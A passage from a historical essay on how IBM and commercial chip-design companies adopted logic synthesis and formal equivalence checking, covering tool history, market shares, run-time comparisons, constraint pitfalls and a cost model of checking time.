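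The same history reports that IBM found 84% of the 3081's logic design problems before it built the hardware. The history attributes this result to simulation, not equivalence checking. Simulation could reveal errors in the flowcharts themselves, which an equivalence check would have missed. By 2000, IBM usually found more than 96% of logic design problems before building the hardware.

The claim about gate-level verification comes from a company history written partly by developers of these tools, and the history doesn't report how many errors SAS caught or how many hours it took. But other evidence suggests that IBM was unusual in using such proofs on a real product. In October 1982, Breuer and Carlan wrote that industry was unlikely to adopt formal proofs soon, because they were tedious and researchers had applied them only to small problems. They mainly meant step-by-step proofs like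 those in geometry. SAS avoided the tedium by handling a narrower question that a program could answer automatically.

### From checking gates to generating them

Darringer said that SAS and the flowcharts "set the stage" for synthesis. For many chips, IBM now had a formal description, a gate design, and a proof that the two matched. In the late 1970s he obtained both descriptions of a fairly simple chip from a designer in Poughkeepsie, where IBM developed its mainframes, and tried to derive the gates from the flowcharts by hand. It seemed feasible, so he proposed a project. Many managers objected that others had already tried and failed.

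Earlier programs had mostly tried to reduce logic to two levels, a layer of AND gates followed by a layer of OR gates. Mathematicians had good methods for minimizing circuits of this form, but IBM's chips had paths 20 or 30 gates deep, and flattening that logic to two levels could make it enormous. For example, a circuit that checks whether an odd number of its 20 inputs are 1 can be built from a chain of 19 XOR gates. In two-level form, it needs 524,288 AND gates, one for each input combination with an odd number of 1s.

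The new program, the Logic Synthesis System (LSS), kept the many levels and improved the circuit at each one in small steps. Darringer and Joyner (1986) explain in their patent application, *Method of designing a logic circuitry*, that it first turned the flowchart-level description into AND and OR gates. It simplified these, converted them to NAND gates, simplified again, then chose components from the chip's library and simplified once more. Each simplification was a local rule that replaced a small group of gates with an equivalent one. For instance, (x AND y) OR (x AND NOT y) equals x, so a wire can replace all four gates. According to the patent *Logic Synthesizer*, the program stored the circuit as boxes connected by wires, and could treat a box such as the odd-number checker as a single component or expand it into gates.

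Darringer (1984), in *LSS*, described the system's goal as hardware suitable for production. That involved about a dozen constraints besides size, including the choice of register types, the wiring of the scan chains and limits on how many gates one signal could drive. The developers did not aim for the smallest possible circuit because they reasoned that human designs weren't optimal either, and that LSS only had to meet the same requirements as designers.

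### How the designers received it

LSS first reproduced three existing chips, and its version of one used one circuit fewer than the human designer's. Darringer told the Computer History Museum that the designer didn't believe this until he had gone through all 20 to 25 pages of logic diagrams. The designer and his colleagues also found the diagrams unreadable, because the program had generated its own signal names and arranged the gates in an unfamiliar way. Trevillyan spent much of her time getting designers to agree on a common layout for the diagrams.

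The breakthrough for LSS came on a project that had started late and without enough engineers. The project was to build a unit of 100 chips that would take over work such as communicating with disks from the mainframe. Its worried manager decided to try synthesis on all of the chips, and after a great deal of work LSS produced 96 automatically. The researchers travelled to Poughkeepsie every week, and the designers demanded to know why the program was generating "this junk". Poughkeepsie then adopted LSS for nearly all its chips. A laboratory in Germany decided that synthesis would not work, and Darringer had to spend a week there explaining how to use it differently. By the late 1980s, he recalled, every IBM chip went through LSS.

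The objections he remembered were about size, readability, quality and ease of use, not about whether the gates might compute the wrong function. SAS may be the reason, since designers could already use it to check that. But we can't tell from this case whether they would have refused synthesis without a checker, because they never had to make that choice. A manager who was short of engineers adopted LSS because he needed the chips.

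It is fairly clear that IBM already required proof that hand-designed logic matched its specification when its synthesis program came into use, although the dates are less clear. The milestone table in *EDA in IBM* gives 1982 as the first year of production use for both SAS and LSS. However, Case and colleagues described comparing hand-made gates with flowcharts in September 1981, and Darringer remembered SAS as already part of the 3081 method when he turned to synthesis.

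### Why synthesized gates still needed a check

LSS consisted largely of rules meant to preserve equivalence. A chain of such rules is guaranteed to preserve the function of the whole circuit only if every rule is correct and the program applies it only where it is valid. The Yosys bug in the previous section came from a rule that was correct for the circuits its developers had in mind but wrong for another. LSS was also changing constantly while designers used it for products.

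Errors elsewhere in the design method could be just as harmful, for example if someone synthesized one version of a description and simulated another. Four of the first 100 chips also needed manual work, and even after LSS had spread through the company, designers sometimes fixed its output by hand to meet a schedule. A proof about the synthesis program alone would not have covered those edits. SAS compared the finished gates with the description, so it could check hand-edited gates as well as synthesized ones.

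Synthesis also made other forms of review harder. Darringer and colleagues report that a seemingly trivial change to the description could produce a completely different set of gates. A reviewer who had read 25 pages of diagrams would have had to start again. Even in the early years, meeting the timing targets usually took about two runs, and each run could produce a new netlist. In the 1990s, IBM's second synthesis program, BooleDozer, reduced the problem by comparing the old and new descriptions and protecting the gates that didn't need to change, which also made verification easier.

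The checker allowed other programs to make more changes to the logic. In the 1970s, IBM's layout software left the logic alone when it placed and wired the gates. Later versions swapped equivalent inputs to shorten wires, and then built scan chains and clock distribution networks. Darringer and colleagues say the changes became more complex as the ability to verify them improved. Besides catching mistakes, the checker let IBM use optimizations that would otherwise have been too risky.

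### Verity and hand-made transistor circuits

In the 1990s, competition to build faster processors led engineers to return to manual design. A standard library of gates could not meet the requirements of some parts of these chips, so engineers designed those parts transistor by transistor. IBM's method still depended on simulating a high-level description and proving that the hardware matched it, but a transistor circuit has no explicit gates to compare.

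IBM introduced its equivalence checker, Verity, in 1994, when commercial checkers were only beginning to appear. Verity first determined which logic function a group of transistors computed. A transistor in a digital circuit acts roughly as a switch. For example, two switches in series might connect an output to 0 when both inputs are 1, while two in parallel connect it to 1 when either input is 0. These four transistors form a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Custom circuits came in many styles, and a wrong interpretation would have made the later proof worthless, so Verity also ran consistency checks on its interpretation.

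It then compared the extracted logic with the high-level description, using several methods from the previous section, including decision diagrams and a search for identical structures. It chose cut points automatically and removed the false differences they caused, tasks that SAS had left largely to the designer. To handle a large chip, it proved the smallest blocks first and used those results to check the larger blocks that contained these smaller ones.

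Many custom circuits also work only if their inputs obey certain restrictions. A fast selector, for instance, can consist of two switches, one that passes a and one that passes b. It works only if exactly one switch is on. If both are on, the circuit connects a directly to b, and if both are off, nothing determines the output. Verity assumed this restriction when it checked the selector, and then had to prove that the block driving the switches always turned on exactly one.

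## Commercial chip design: from gate-level simulation to equivalence checking

Outside IBM, unlike within it, synthesis programs arrived before equivalence checkers. Synopsys, then a start-up, announced the synthesis program Design Compiler in 1988, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Software vendors began selling equivalence checkers only in the mid-1990s. Until then, engineers who bought a synthesis program needed another way to check that its netlists were correct.

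### Better circuits than the engineers' own

Synopsys grew out of a group at General Electric led by Aart de Geus. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Aart de Geus* (2009), he recalled that the group's first synthesis program, SOCRATES, turned a logic function into a netlist in about 20 minutes, typically with fewer gates than a person would have used. When one of the General Electric circuit designers in the next row of cubicles saw a faster arrangement for some of the gates, the group added it to the program as a rule. General Electric left the semiconductor business after a slump in 1985, and by September 1987 de Geus had raised about $4.7 million to continue the work as a separate company.

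Harvey Jones, who became chief executive of Synopsys, thought customers had good reason to be cautious. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Harvey Jones* (2009), he explained that a chip project already involves many risky decisions, so engineers try to keep everything else the same. A new design method could ruin a schedule on which their whole company depended. Synopsys therefore began by offering to improve a circuit that customers had already designed, while their project went ahead as planned. They could use the new version if it was better and lost nothing if it wasn't. Jones said that once engineers trusted the optimizer, they readily moved on to the compiler, which produced the initial gates from a written description.

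The workstation maker Sun Microsystems was Synopsys's first critical customer. In late 1987 or early 1988, Sun gave Synopsys a finished circuit as a test, and within minutes the program produced a version that was 30% smaller and 30% faster. De Geus remembered the first reaction as "This is wrong", since someone had spent weeks or months on the circuit. Sun's engineers checked the result and reported two or three weeks later that it worked. Other customers reacted similarly. De Geus told EE Journal's *Three Chords and the Truth* that some had said, "This is clearly magic; something must be wrong".

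Their suspicion was sensible, because an optimizer can also make a circuit smaller by dropping part of its function, as in the first section's example of the selector with the missing gate. But a customer who submits an existing circuit is well placed to find such an error, because the old version can serve as the reference and the team probably already has tests for it with known results. Whatever method Sun used, it checked the result itself and did not have to rely on Synopsys's word.

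De Geus also believed that Synopsys overtook its competitors because its circuits were better. Two start-ups, SiLC and Trimeter, were about a year ahead, he told EE Journal, but SiLC's circuits could not compete with those of human designers. Trimeter relied on users to keep adding optimization rules, until adding another made the results worse. Synopsys had built static timing analysis into its optimizer, so the program could find the slowest path through a circuit and shorten it. As a founder describing rivals he defeated, de Geus may have left out other reasons. He and Jones agree on the main point, that customers came for better circuits and that Synopsys arranged the first trials so they could check the results at little risk.

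### Rerunning the tests on the gates

Engineers relied on simulation to check every netlist of a new chip, a harder task than checking one finished circuit. The availability of a good simulator influenced which language Synopsys supported first. VHDL, from a US government programme, was open to everyone but had no tools. Verilog belonged to a private company, Gateway Design Automation, whose simulator had become the standard for gate-level circuits. Jones told the Computer History Museum that Synopsys wanted a language with simulation tools as solid as its own optimizer, so it persuaded Gateway to let it synthesize from Verilog. The two companies then helped sell each other's products, and a visit from one company's salesman often led to a visit from the other's.

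A customer with both products could rerun the RTL tests on the netlist, using models of the library's cells. Any difference in the outputs pointed to an error in the netlist, in the cell models or in the test setup.

This method was slow. In Siemens' *The Many Flavors of Equivalence Checking*, Joe Hupcey, who markets equivalence checking tools, writes that most project schedules made it virtually impossible to run the whole RTL test suite on the gates. Engineers also had to repeat whatever tests they did run, because synthesizing the design again or inserting scan circuitry produced a new netlist.

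Even a test that triggers an error may fail to reveal it. The faulty selector stores a wrong value in `q` when a = 1, b = 0 and s = 1. Suppose `q` feeds a transmission-error counter that the test program never reads. The wrong value never reaches an output that the test compares, so the test passes. An equivalence checker treats `q` as a compare point, so it finds the difference however the rest of the chip uses the value.

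### When the checkers went on sale

Chrysalis Symbolic Design, a company near Boston, sold the first of the three checkers that came to dominate the market. *Job Opportunities at Chrysalis* (Silver, 1996), a notice posted on 12 March 1996, lists AMD, Sun and Toshiba as users of the company's checker, Design VERIFYer, so it must have gone on sale somewhat earlier. Chrysalis called it the first formal verification tool proven in production. That could be true only of commercial products, because IBM had used its own checker on mainframes more than a decade before. By 1999 about 100 companies, including IBM, used Chrysalis's tools, according to Tech Monitor.

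Synopsys launched its own checker, Formality, in February 1998, ten years after Design Compiler. Verplex Systems, founded in 1997, first called its product Tuxedo LEC (for "logic equivalence checker"). In May 2001 Verplex announced that designers at the electronics company Agilent had used Tuxedo for more than two years, so it was in use by about spring 1999. In an August 2001 press release, Verplex (2001) introduced Tuxedo's successor, the better-known Conformal, priced at $105,000.

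These dates conflict with an often repeated account. Hogan (2016), in *Jim Hogan on how "this is not your father's formal verification"*, writes that for most chip designers formal tools first appeared in 1999, as Verplex's Conformal. The year fits Tuxedo, but Conformal did not yet exist under that name, and Chrysalis had been supplying large chip makers for at least three years. Hogan also places Design Compiler after Cadence's purchase of Gateway in 1989, while the Japanese museum dates it to 1988. His account is an industry investor's recollection and is more useful for the attitudes he describes than for its dates.

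In 1999 Avant!, a vendor of chip-layout software, bought Chrysalis. Tech Monitor reported at the time that Chrysalis had 64% of the verification market, citing the research firm Dataquest. That figure was probably out of date. A few days later, Tech Monitor quoted an analyst at Credit Suisse First Boston, Erach Desai, who gave 64% as Chrysalis's share in 1997 and only 42% for 1998. Formality had taken 41% in its first year. DeepChip's *Synopsys Formality, Verplex LEC, Mentor FormalPro* (2003), a collection of letters from chip designers, also reproduces Dataquest's figures for 2000 and 2001:

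| Year | Design VERIFYer | Formality | Verplex | Total market | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 64% | not yet on sale | not given | not given | Desai, in Tech Monitor |
| 1998 | 42% | 41% | not given | not given | Desai, in Tech Monitor |
| 2000 | 13% | 44% | 33% | $31.8 million | Dataquest, in DeepChip |
| 2001 | not listed separately | 47% | 45% | $47.7 million | Dataquest, in DeepChip |

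Chrysalis's product, Design VERIFYer, lost most of its share within three years. Reuters' *Synopsys Agrees to Acquire Avant* (2001) reported that Synopsys had agreed in December 2001 to buy Avant! for about $769 million. The deal gave Synopsys Design VERIFYer, which its own checker, Formality, had displaced. By 2003 Synopsys was moving Design VERIFYer's users to Formality. One of them complained to DeepChip that circuits that had passed with the old tool did not work with the new one, and that Synopsys couldn't explain why.

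The market for equivalence checkers was small in the 1990s. Dataquest put it at $22 million in 1998 after growth of 75%, according to the trade site Design & Reuse, which implies less than $13 million in 1997. Desai estimated that Chrysalis had revenues of about $15 million in 1998, and if that was 42% of the market, the total was about $36 million. The two estimates may have counted different products. A rival checker called Tornado cost $70,000 in 1999, according to *Verysys To Introduce New Tornado Equivalence Checker* (1999). At that price, $22 million would have paid for about 310 licences and $36 million for about 510. The true number could be quite different because prices varied and vendors also charged for support, but checkers were clearly not yet standard for every design team.

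### Did engineers wait for a checker?

Two recollections are evidence that engineers worried about whether synthesized netlists were correct. They come closest to supporting a claim sometimes made in the industry, that engineers accepted these netlists only once equivalence checking could confirm them, but neither says that engineers refused to use synthesis in the meantime. Hogan writes that Design Compiler had everyone asking how they could know its gates matched their RTL. Semiconductor Engineering calls the availability of checkers a key factor in bringing synthesis into the mainstream. The two sources also share a commercial interest, since Hogan signed his article as a board member of OneSpin and the Semiconductor Engineering article promotes OneSpin's checker.

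The strict version of the claim cannot be true, because synthesis was already in broad use for custom chips when vendors began selling checkers in the mid-1990s. If Hogan were right that most designers first encountered a checker in 1999, the strict version would also imply that those designers did without synthesis for eleven years after Design Compiler appeared.

Chrysalis's recruitment shows how common synthesis had become. In a March 1996 notice, Silver asked applicants for one position to have spent three to five years designing complex chips in VHDL or Verilog "using Synopsys synthesis", so they must have started between 1991 and 1993. The person hired would introduce customers' chip designers to equivalence checking, which the notice called a new verification technology.

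Engineers also kept using gate-level simulation for several years after equivalence checkers arrived. In June 1999 the announcement of Tornado still advertised that buyers could stop running gate-level simulation after each synthesis run. That summer Tech Monitor described mathematical methods as replacing simulation because verification could not keep up with chips of tens of millions of gates. In 2003 an anonymous engineer called equivalence checking "a crutch tool to catch bad coding habits" and told DeepChip that they had never worked on a design that required formal verification.

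Chip makers' rules about equivalence checking can't explain the early acceptance of synthesis either. A chip maker can decide which tools engineers must use before it will manufacture a design. The Japanese company NEC made Conformal the formal verification standard for all its technology development in January 2002, as Verplex (2002) announced, but this was 14 years after Design Compiler appeared. Such decisions did help to spread the checkers. An engineer at Motorola told DeepChip that he had chosen Formality because his customer used it.

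The evidence suggests that engineers wanted some independent check on synthesized gates from the beginning, but accepted an incomplete one because synthesis saved so much work and often produced better circuits. These benefits outweighed the objections, as they had at IBM, where synthesis got its breakthrough from a manager who was short of engineers. Equivalence checking then replaced gate-level simulation, which was becoming too slow for larger chips.

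Semiconductor Engineering may still be right about the later stages. Some teams with very large chips or little tolerance for risk could have waited to use synthesis until they could buy a checker, and others might have synthesized less if each new netlist had required weeks of simulation. Settling this would require knowing how many teams delayed synthesis for lack of a checker, and neither recollection includes a number.

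### Why trust the checker?

Hogan raises the objection that many designers saw formal verification as "rocket science" and disliked relying on a tool whose workings they couldn't follow. Buying a checker only replaced the question of whether to trust Design Compiler with whether to trust the checker. He replies that engineers are practical, and that they learned to trust formal tools because the tools worked and made their lives easier.

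Experience with a checker is better at exposing false alarms than false proofs of equivalence. An engineer who doubts a reported difference can simulate the counterexample, so false alarms come to light quickly. Hupcey claims, without offering data, that designers' own mistakes or ambiguities in the constraints they give the synthesis tool cause 99% of unwanted differences. A false proof is much harder to notice because it comes with no counterexample to simulate. The team learns of the mistake only if another test finds it or the chip fails and someone traces the fault back to synthesis. Years of trouble-free use show that false proofs rarely caused visible problems, but they can't show how often such proofs occurred.

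Users could test a checker by planting an error. Joe Hasting, an engineer at Agere Systems, told DeepChip that he had compared three checkers on a design with about 30,000 registers and 200,000 gates. He altered a single cell and looked at where the tools located the fault. Formality listed over 6,000 wires as possible causes. Conformal listed ten, and one of the two it rated as certain was the cell he had changed. Hasting could not account for every register in the reports from the third checker, Mentor's FormalPro, so he put little trust in its results and didn't complete this test with it. One planted fault is a small sample, but it gave him direct evidence that a checker could detect an error, which a long series of passes would not have given.

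The letters to DeepChip also suggest that users judged the checkers by their latest experience with them. Among those who preferred either Formality or Verplex's checker, 82% chose Verplex's in 2001, 54% in 2002 and 30% in 2003, after Synopsys had improved Formality. These were small groups of volunteers (only 20 people expressed a preference in 2003), so the percentages are weak evidence about the market, but they fit Hogan's description of practical engineers who go by results. However, several correspondents had chosen a checker for reasons unrelated to its reliability, such as a package deal with a vendor that already supplied their other tools.

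One correspondent, Tom Thatcher, was uneasy about using a checker and a synthesis tool from the same company. If Synopsys used the same program to read Verilog in both products, and that program misread a certain kind of line, Design Compiler would build the wrong circuit, Formality would derive the same wrong function from the RTL, and the comparison would pass. Verplex made a selling point of its independence. According to Electronic Design's *Formal Verification Expands To Full Systems-On-A-Chip*, a later version of Conformal took no "side files", which a synthesis tool can use to pass information to the checker. This reduced the risk of carrying the synthesis tool's assumptions into the check.

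Checkers from outside the synthesis vendor had a disadvantage. An engineer at the chip company Pixim expected Formality always to handle Design Compiler's netlists better than competing checkers, because Synopsys could adapt it to every change in the synthesis program. Equivalence is easier to prove when the checker has a record of the optimizations. An outside checker has to work out how the two designs correspond without that record, and may more often end without an answer.

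Another letter described a problem that even a perfect checker would have missed. Synopsys sold DesignWare, a library of ready-made components that customers could use in their RTL. Each component came in two versions, one that customers simulated and an encrypted one from which Design Compiler built the gates. Formality compared the gates with the encrypted version, so its proof did not cover the version that customers had tested. If the two versions differed, the chip could be wrong even though both the RTL simulation and the equivalence check had succeeded. Verplex's checker could not read the encrypted version. Hasting got around this for one component by writing his own gate-level version, proving it correct in Formality and giving it to Conformal as part of the reference.

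Gate-level simulation can reveal such a mismatch because it runs the customer's tests on the gates. This may be one reason teams kept using it alongside a checker. An engineer at Hewlett-Packard told DeepChip that Formality was a vital part of his team's method. The team had planned to cut back on gate-level simulation in its latest project, he wrote, but "chickened out and ran lots of gate sims anyway".

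## A 2002 comparison of two checkers: what the checking stage cost

An equivalence check could take a few minutes or fail to finish in three weeks, and the size of the netlist did little to predict which. Steve Golson, an engineer at Trilobyte Systems in Massachusetts, spent about a year checking extensive late edits (ECOs) to a netlist of several million gates. He started with Design VERIFYer, the checker that Synopsys had acquired from Avant!, then repeated part of the work with Synopsys's own Formality. *Golson's Comparison Of Formality vs. Chrysalis Design VERIFYer* (Golson, 2002) gives the run times of both.

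He used 63 designs, ranging from 343 to 1.28 million cells. Both tools ran on a 750 MHz Sun Blade 1000 workstation. Every check compared a netlist with a reference netlist (gate to gate), which is usually easier than checking a netlist against RTL.

The table shows nine of the designs. "Identical" means that both versions of the design had the same gates and connections.

| Design | Cells | Registers | Structure | Design VERIFYer (hours) | Formality (hours) |
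|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 100,143 | 20,261 | identical | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| M39 | 26,558 | 3,079 | identical | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| M13 | 73,829 | 5,920 | different | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| M17 | 64,583 | 7,592 | different | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| M7 | 90,412 | 13,862 | different | 19.5 | 1.0 |
| M36 | 26,878 | 2,652 | different | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| M37 | 26,780 | 0 | different | stopped after 531 | 0.6 |
| M3 | 108,025 | 16,890 | different | 202.2, with timeouts | 0.6 |
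| M1 | 1,282,859 | 165,728 | different | not tried | 3.9 |

Both tools checked each of the 37 structurally identical designs in 12 minutes or less. Design VERIFYer was usually faster on these designs and needed less memory.

The ranking reversed on the other 26 designs, where Formality was faster. Both tools finished 21 of them, which took Design VERIFYer about 56 hours in total and Formality about 5. On M37 and a second design of the same size, Design VERIFYer had not finished when Golson stopped it after 531 hours, or 22 days. Formality took 0.6 hours for one and 0.7 for the other. It also completed the largest design in under four hours.

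The comparison covers one engineer's experience with one set of netlists and one version of each tool. Several designs have exactly the same numbers of cells and registers as another design, so they may be near-copies rather than independent tests. Golson compared speed and convenience, and did not test whether either checker missed errors. He recorded only computer time, although he mentioned that his experience with Design VERIFYer had probably made Formality easier to set up.

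### Why size predicts run time poorly

Golson remarked that cell and register counts did not perfectly predict run time, and that a design's underlying complexity mattered a great deal. M36 and M37 differ by only 98 cells, yet Design VERIFYer finished one in about an hour and could not finish the other in three weeks.

One visible difference is that M37 has no registers. A checker can split M36 at its registers into more than 2,600 separate comparisons, but it can compare M37 only at its outputs, and the logic cone behind an output may run through much of the block. M37's function may also have made the check harder, but Golson doesn't say what it computed.

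Similarity between the two versions also matters, because the checker relies on the internal signals they share. The more an optimizer or engineer has rearranged the logic, the larger the pieces the checker has to prove equivalent in one step.

Some kinds of logic are hard to check even in small circuits. In *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied datapath circuits, which do arithmetic on whole binary numbers. In one industrial example, they used a SAT solver to try to prove 48 pairs of internal signals equal. The solver took less than a hundredth of a second on a pair with 4,280 gates and 96 inputs, but had no answer after an hour on a pair with 950 gates and 28 inputs.

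Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to long chains of XOR gates, which are common in adders and multipliers. An AND gate outputs 0 as soon as one input is 0, so a solver can often ignore everything behind the other input. An XOR gate's output always depends on both inputs, so the solver cannot take this shortcut. In the worst case, its proof grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

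Brute force worked better on the small pair. A program that tried all 2²⁸ input combinations, about 268 million, took 2.9 seconds, because a computer can evaluate many combinations with each instruction. But each additional input doubles the work. Circuits with 32 inputs took up to four minutes and circuits with 40 inputs would take about half a day, so the 96-input pair would have taken far too long to check this way.

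Chen and colleagues therefore wrote a checker that estimates how much of the logic consists of XOR chains and chooses between the two methods for each pair. With a limit of one hour per circuit, it proved 45 of 50 industrial datapath comparisons, while ABC, a well-known open-source tool, proved 25. ABC ran on a modern server, and the smallest comparison it failed to prove had only 2,647 gates. Formality had checked a netlist almost 500 times that size on Golson's 2002 workstation.

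### Matching the registers and preparing the check

Matching registers by name doesn't always work, because synthesis tools change names and sometimes move the boundaries of logic cones (Wilson, 2003, *Issues lurk behind formal equivalence checking*). The checker must then try to match the cones by structure, which is slow and may leave some for an engineer to resolve.

The engineer can write a rule to match register names. In the first section's selector, for example, the RTL register `q` became `q_reg` in the netlist, and a single rule that removes the ending `_reg` could match thousands of such registers. In *Survey compares formal verification tools*, Philipson (2001) describes pairing the remaining registers by hand as the last resort.

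Golson quotes a Synopsys specialist who warned that a rule may affect more registers than its author intended. Formality therefore applied new rules only to registers it had not yet matched.

A wrong match normally makes the comparison fail, and the engineer has to spend time finding out why. It can't produce a false proof on its own. If both registers in a pair start with the same value and the logic feeding them computes the same function, they will always hold the same value, whatever their names.

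Correctly matched designs can still fail because of legitimate changes to the netlist. The first section mentioned scan circuitry, which the user must switch off for the check. The Formality manual from Synopsys describes several others:

- **Clock buffers.** A single clock signal is too weak to drive thousands of registers, so layout tools send it through amplifying gates. The netlist then has several clock wires where the RTL has one, and the user has to declare them equivalent.
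- **Clock gating.** To save power, a tool can stop the clock of registers whose values are not changing. This adds a storage element that has no partner in the RTL, and changes the logic at the clock inputs.
- **Inverted registers.** An optimizer can move an inverter from a register's input to its output. The register then stores the opposite value from its partner, although the circuit behaves the same.

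Some of these settings make the check slower. The clock-gating setting applies to the whole design, even if only a few registers need it. Formality could also look for inverted registers automatically. According to the manual, this search may take a long time if the designs really differ, and users should resolve all other setup problems first.

### Constraints and the danger of a wrong one

Cutting a design at its registers, like cutting it at internal signals, can cause false differences because the check also includes register values that never occur in a working chip.

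Feng, Gutierrez and colleagues at the processor company AMD described this problem around 2010 in *Using Model Checking to Prove Constraints of Combinational Equivalence Checking*. Their example is a four-bit register B that always has exactly one bit set to 1. The RTL passes B to the output if it has one of these four values, and outputs 1111 otherwise. Since B never has any other value, the netlist passes B to the output in every case. The checker reports a difference for an impossible value such as B = 1011.

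The engineer can remove the false difference by adding a constraint that exactly one bit of B is 1. Engineers at AMD found most constraints by manually studying the design or the larger block around it. They added constraints only to resolve false differences.

A mistaken constraint can hide a real error. Suppose the netlist inverts every bit of B, and the engineer tells the checker to consider only B = 0000. The RTL outputs 1111 because 0000 is not one of the four expected values, and the netlist outputs 1111 because it inverts 0000. The check passes, although the netlist is wrong for all four values that B can have.

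AMD therefore required its engineers to prove the constraints as well. They used model checking, which tries to prove that a property holds in every state a circuit can reach. Model checking also produced inconclusive results, and some proofs ran for days without progress. In those cases, the engineers tried to violate the constraint with random simulation. If they couldn't, they added it to the RTL as a condition to be checked during the ordinary tests. An equivalence proof that assumed such a constraint was only as reliable as those tests.

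Cohen, Gordon and colleagues explain in *Designers Work Less with Quality Formal Equivalence Checking* that Intel's engineers usually checked hand-modified circuits one block at a time, using written assumptions about the surrounding logic. The engineers had a similar obligation to prove later that this logic satisfied the assumptions.

### Tracing differences and resolving inconclusive results

When the checker finds a real difference, the engineer has a counterexample but still needs to locate the faulty gates. Design VERIFYer listed the netlist wires that carried each RTL signal. For the signal `make_it_idle`, it showed that wire `n15216` carried the same value and `n15221` the opposite. Golson found this useful for planning hand edits and could not find an equivalent feature in Formality.

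Each repair requires another check. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, reports that engineers making late edits by hand typically needed about three rounds of editing and checking. Because this work came just before the design went to the factory, any delay could postpone the chip.

An inconclusive result gives the engineer no counterexample to start from. Synopsys' *What is Equivalence Checking?* suggests running the unresolved parts again with more effort. The engineer can also try other solver settings, add cut points, or repeat synthesis without the optimization that caused the trouble. None of these is certain to work, and Golson never managed to resolve the timeouts that Design VERIFYer reported for M3.

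Inconclusive results can still take days to resolve by hand, according to Atreya (2025) in *Transforming Equivalence Checking with Conformal AI Studio*, a blog post from Cadence, the current vendor of Conformal. The post advertises a feature that automates some of the trial and error by running several combinations of solver settings and using machine learning to choose among them.

### Change records and the trust they require

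A checker spends much of its time reconstructing changes that the synthesis tool could have reported. In February 2003 Wilson wrote that Synopsys was starting to make its tools record their changes to names and structures so that the checker could use these records for matching. By 2007 Design Compiler could write an "automated setup file" for Formality. Tech Design Forum's *Fixing late ECOs in ARM core subsystems at STMicroelectronics*, which describes the chip maker's method, shows the usual sequence, in which Design Compiler produces the netlist and this file, and Formality then checks the netlist.

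These records are especially useful for arithmetic. Li and Stratman (2025), two Cadence managers, point out in their talk *The Future of Functional ECO Automation and Logical Equivalence Checking* that multiplying two 32-bit numbers means adding 32 partial results with 31 adders, which a synthesis tool can arrange in an enormous number of ways. With a record of the arrangement, the checker can rebuild the reference in the same form. The two circuits then share many internal signals again, which makes the proof much easier.

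How much the engineer has to trust the synthesis tool depends on how the checker uses the record. A wrong entry about a register's name only causes a wrong match, but an entry that rules out certain values is more dangerous because it works like one of AMD's constraints.

Suppose a controller has four states, but a fault in the synthesis tool makes it treat the fourth as impossible. The tool removes the logic for that state and writes a record that lists only the other three. If the checker accepts the list without proof, it ignores the fourth state and passes the faulty netlist. A single error could therefore affect both the circuit and the check, even if the two programs shared no code.

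The 2007 manual warns that Formality did not verify state encodings that users supplied. Users also had to change a setting before Formality would use Design Compiler's own records of state encodings. In 2022, Palepu and Patil described a safer procedure for arithmetic, in which Formality processes the records independently and verifies them before using them. If the checker does this for every entry that could affect the result, a faulty record can slow the check down but can't make a wrong netlist pass.

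Checkers from other vendors may not benefit from the same records. Stratman (2025), in *Conformal AI Studio*, promotes Conformal as an auditor for any company's synthesis tools, but also says Cadence is working to make it perform best with Cadence's own tools.

### How checking affects the length of a project

Most recent figures for how long checking takes come from the companies that sell the checkers. In Synopsys' *Innovations in Formality Equivalence Checking* (2021), Todd Buzan, who led Formality's development, said that a block of a chip goes through about 50 synthesis runs in an average project. He also said that with competitors' checkers, a successful check took longer than synthesis once setup and engineers' time were included. He was promoting his own product, but a team may have to repeat the check after each of those runs.

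Late changes have also become a larger part of the work. Li and Stratman estimate that around 2010 they took up the last 1–3% of a project and consisted of one or two edits of up to 20 gates. Their estimate for 2023 is 5–20% or more, with 10 to over 100 edits, some larger than 1,000 gates. These percentages include making the changes as well as checking them. ABC had a lot of trouble with datapath logic, and in a December 2025 interview that Design & Reuse summarized, Li said this kind of logic had grown from 5% to as much as 70% of some blocks.

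Newer tools may take less time. According to Design & Reuse, the chip companies Renesas and MediaTek reported that Cadence's latest software roughly halved the run time of automated late changes. The benefit to a whole project depends on how much of its time went into that step.

A simple formula relates the cost of checking to the time that automation saves. Let the length of the old project be 1, and let p be the share of it that engineers spent on the work they now automate. The rest of the project, 1 − p, takes as long as before. If the automated work is s times as fast, it takes p/s. Finally, let c be the added checking time, also as a share of the old project. The new project takes (1 − p) + p/s + c, so

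speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s + c).

Without c, this is Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to calculate how much a program gains when one part of it runs faster.

Suppose that designing gates by hand took 40% of a 50-week project and that synthesis is 20 times as fast, so p = 0.4 and s = 20. Synthesis then reduces the 20 weeks of gate design to one.

| Added checking (c) | Length of new project | Speedup |
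|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 weeks | 1.61 |
| 0.03 | 32.5 weeks | 1.54 |
| 0.30 | 46 weeks | 1.09 |
| 0.38 | 50 weeks | 1.00 |

The gain disappears when c equals p − p/s, which is 0.38 here. Checking then takes all 19 weeks that the team saved.

When checking is slow, a faster synthesis tool hardly helps. With c = 0.30, even instant synthesis would raise the speedup only from 1.09 to 1.11, while halving the checking time would raise it from 1.09 to 1.30.

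Golson's numbers give a sense of how large c could be. Waiting for the 531-hour run on M37 would add 3.2 weeks to the 50-week project, or c = 0.06, and the team would still have no answer. Formality checked all 26 structurally different designs in about 12 hours, or 0.0015 of the project. Repeating those checks 50 times on one computer would take 3.6 weeks, or c = 0.07. A team with several computers could run many of these checks in parallel or overnight, and only the time it spends waiting counts towards c.

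Engineers' time is harder to hide this way. If one engineer has to resolve ten inconclusive results one after another, and each takes two working days, the project takes four weeks longer and c is 0.08.

The term c should include only checking that the team didn't do before, because the old project's length already includes the old checks. IBM's engineers had proved their hand-designed gates equivalent to the flowcharts before they adopted synthesis, so doing the same for synthesized gates added little. For a team that used to simulate its gates, c can be negative. If simulation took 5% of the old project and an equivalence check that replaces it takes 2%, c is −0.03, and the speedup in the example rises from 1.61 to 1.69.

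## FPGA synthesis that moves registers: when checking limits optimization

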